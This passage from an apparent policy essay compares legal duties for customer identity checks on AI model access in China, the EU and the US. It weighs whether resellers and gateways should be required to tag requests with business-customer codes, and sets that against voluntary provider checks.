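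Chinese providers must publish which groups and uses their service is suitable for, a requirement closer to the EU's concept of intended purpose than to a customer's stated purpose. The rules cover who users are and whether content is legal, and do not require providers to check a customer's traffic against a declared use. Chinese law prohibits a good deal of political criticism, so the records that identify a fraudster can also identify a student who asked about a banned subject.

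### Who can run each check, and who has to

The parties that can run a check most easily are often not the ones with a legal duty.

| Party | What it is best placed to check | Main legal duties that bear on the checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Whether requests fit a stated purpose; links between accounts | EU: document the model and, for the most capable ones, reduce systemic risk. China: verify identity, act on illegal use and report it |
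| Cloud platform | The customer's company, payments and history | US: may need to account for large amounts of computing power supplied to Chinese companies |
| Reseller or gateway | Which business customer sent a request | None specific to AI models in the EU or the US, unless it also counts as a provider |
| Business customer | Who the end users are and what the product is for | EU: tell people that they are talking to an AI system; from December 2027, the duties for high-risk systems |

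US sanctions law also bars every company in the table that falls under US jurisdiction from doing business with people and firms on the Treasury's list. A company can be liable even if it did not know whom it was dealing with. This gives providers a good reason to check customers' names against the list, but not to ask what customers want the model for.

Suppose the parcel gang buys access in Europe from a reseller that uses a gateway, so the model provider sees only the gateway's account. No AI rule requires the reseller to ask the gang anything or the gateway to pass on a code. The model provider has duties concerning its model, but none concerning this customer. If the police investigate, they can demand whatever records each company happens to have kept.

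European supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which oversees the model provider, and national authorities, which are responsible for most systems that customers build. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, which was due by August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). For some time, then, a customer that lies about a high-risk use will be more likely to face action from its model provider than from its government.

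### A legal duty or a company's choice

The June episode weakens the claim that voluntary checks keep governments out of decisions about access. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, officials decided by letter who could use two models, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. A statute could set out who must verify whom, on what grounds a customer may lose access, and where the customer can appeal. A private letter gives customers none of this, and a provider's terms give them little of it.

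A law could also solve problems that no provider can solve alone, such as losing customers to competitors that ask for less information. A provider cannot force a gateway that also sells its competitors' models to identify the businesses behind the requests. It may hesitate to warn another company about a suspected customer for fear of being sued, whereas FATF's standards protect bank staff who report suspicions in good faith. In Europe, a clear legal duty would give the provider a firmer legal basis under data protection law for reading some of its customers' traffic.

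Supporters of voluntary checks can point out that nobody has measured how much misuse the checks prevent. A law would lock in one method before anyone knows whether it works, and the EU has already had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months because the preparations were not ready. Banks' experience suggests that fining providers for missing offenders would lead them to report doubtful customers in bulk and turn away small ones.

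Another objection is that governments could use the records to cut off foreigners. In June, Anthropic had to switch its models off for Americans as well, so the order also hurt the government's own voters and companies. If a law had required Anthropic to record every user's nationality, it could have cut off only the foreigners, and the order might have lasted much longer. President Macron warned the American companies that month that such a switch would damage them too. Their customers can turn to Chinese models, which handled about 61% of the text passing through the gateway OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. No KYC law would cover the ones customers run on their own computers.

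These objections are strongest against a law that would make every provider collect customers' passports and intended uses. They are much weaker against one that would make resellers and gateways record which business customer sent each request and attach a code to it, as banks must attach the sender's details to a wire transfer. The second law would not require anyone to read more conversations or learn anyone's nationality.
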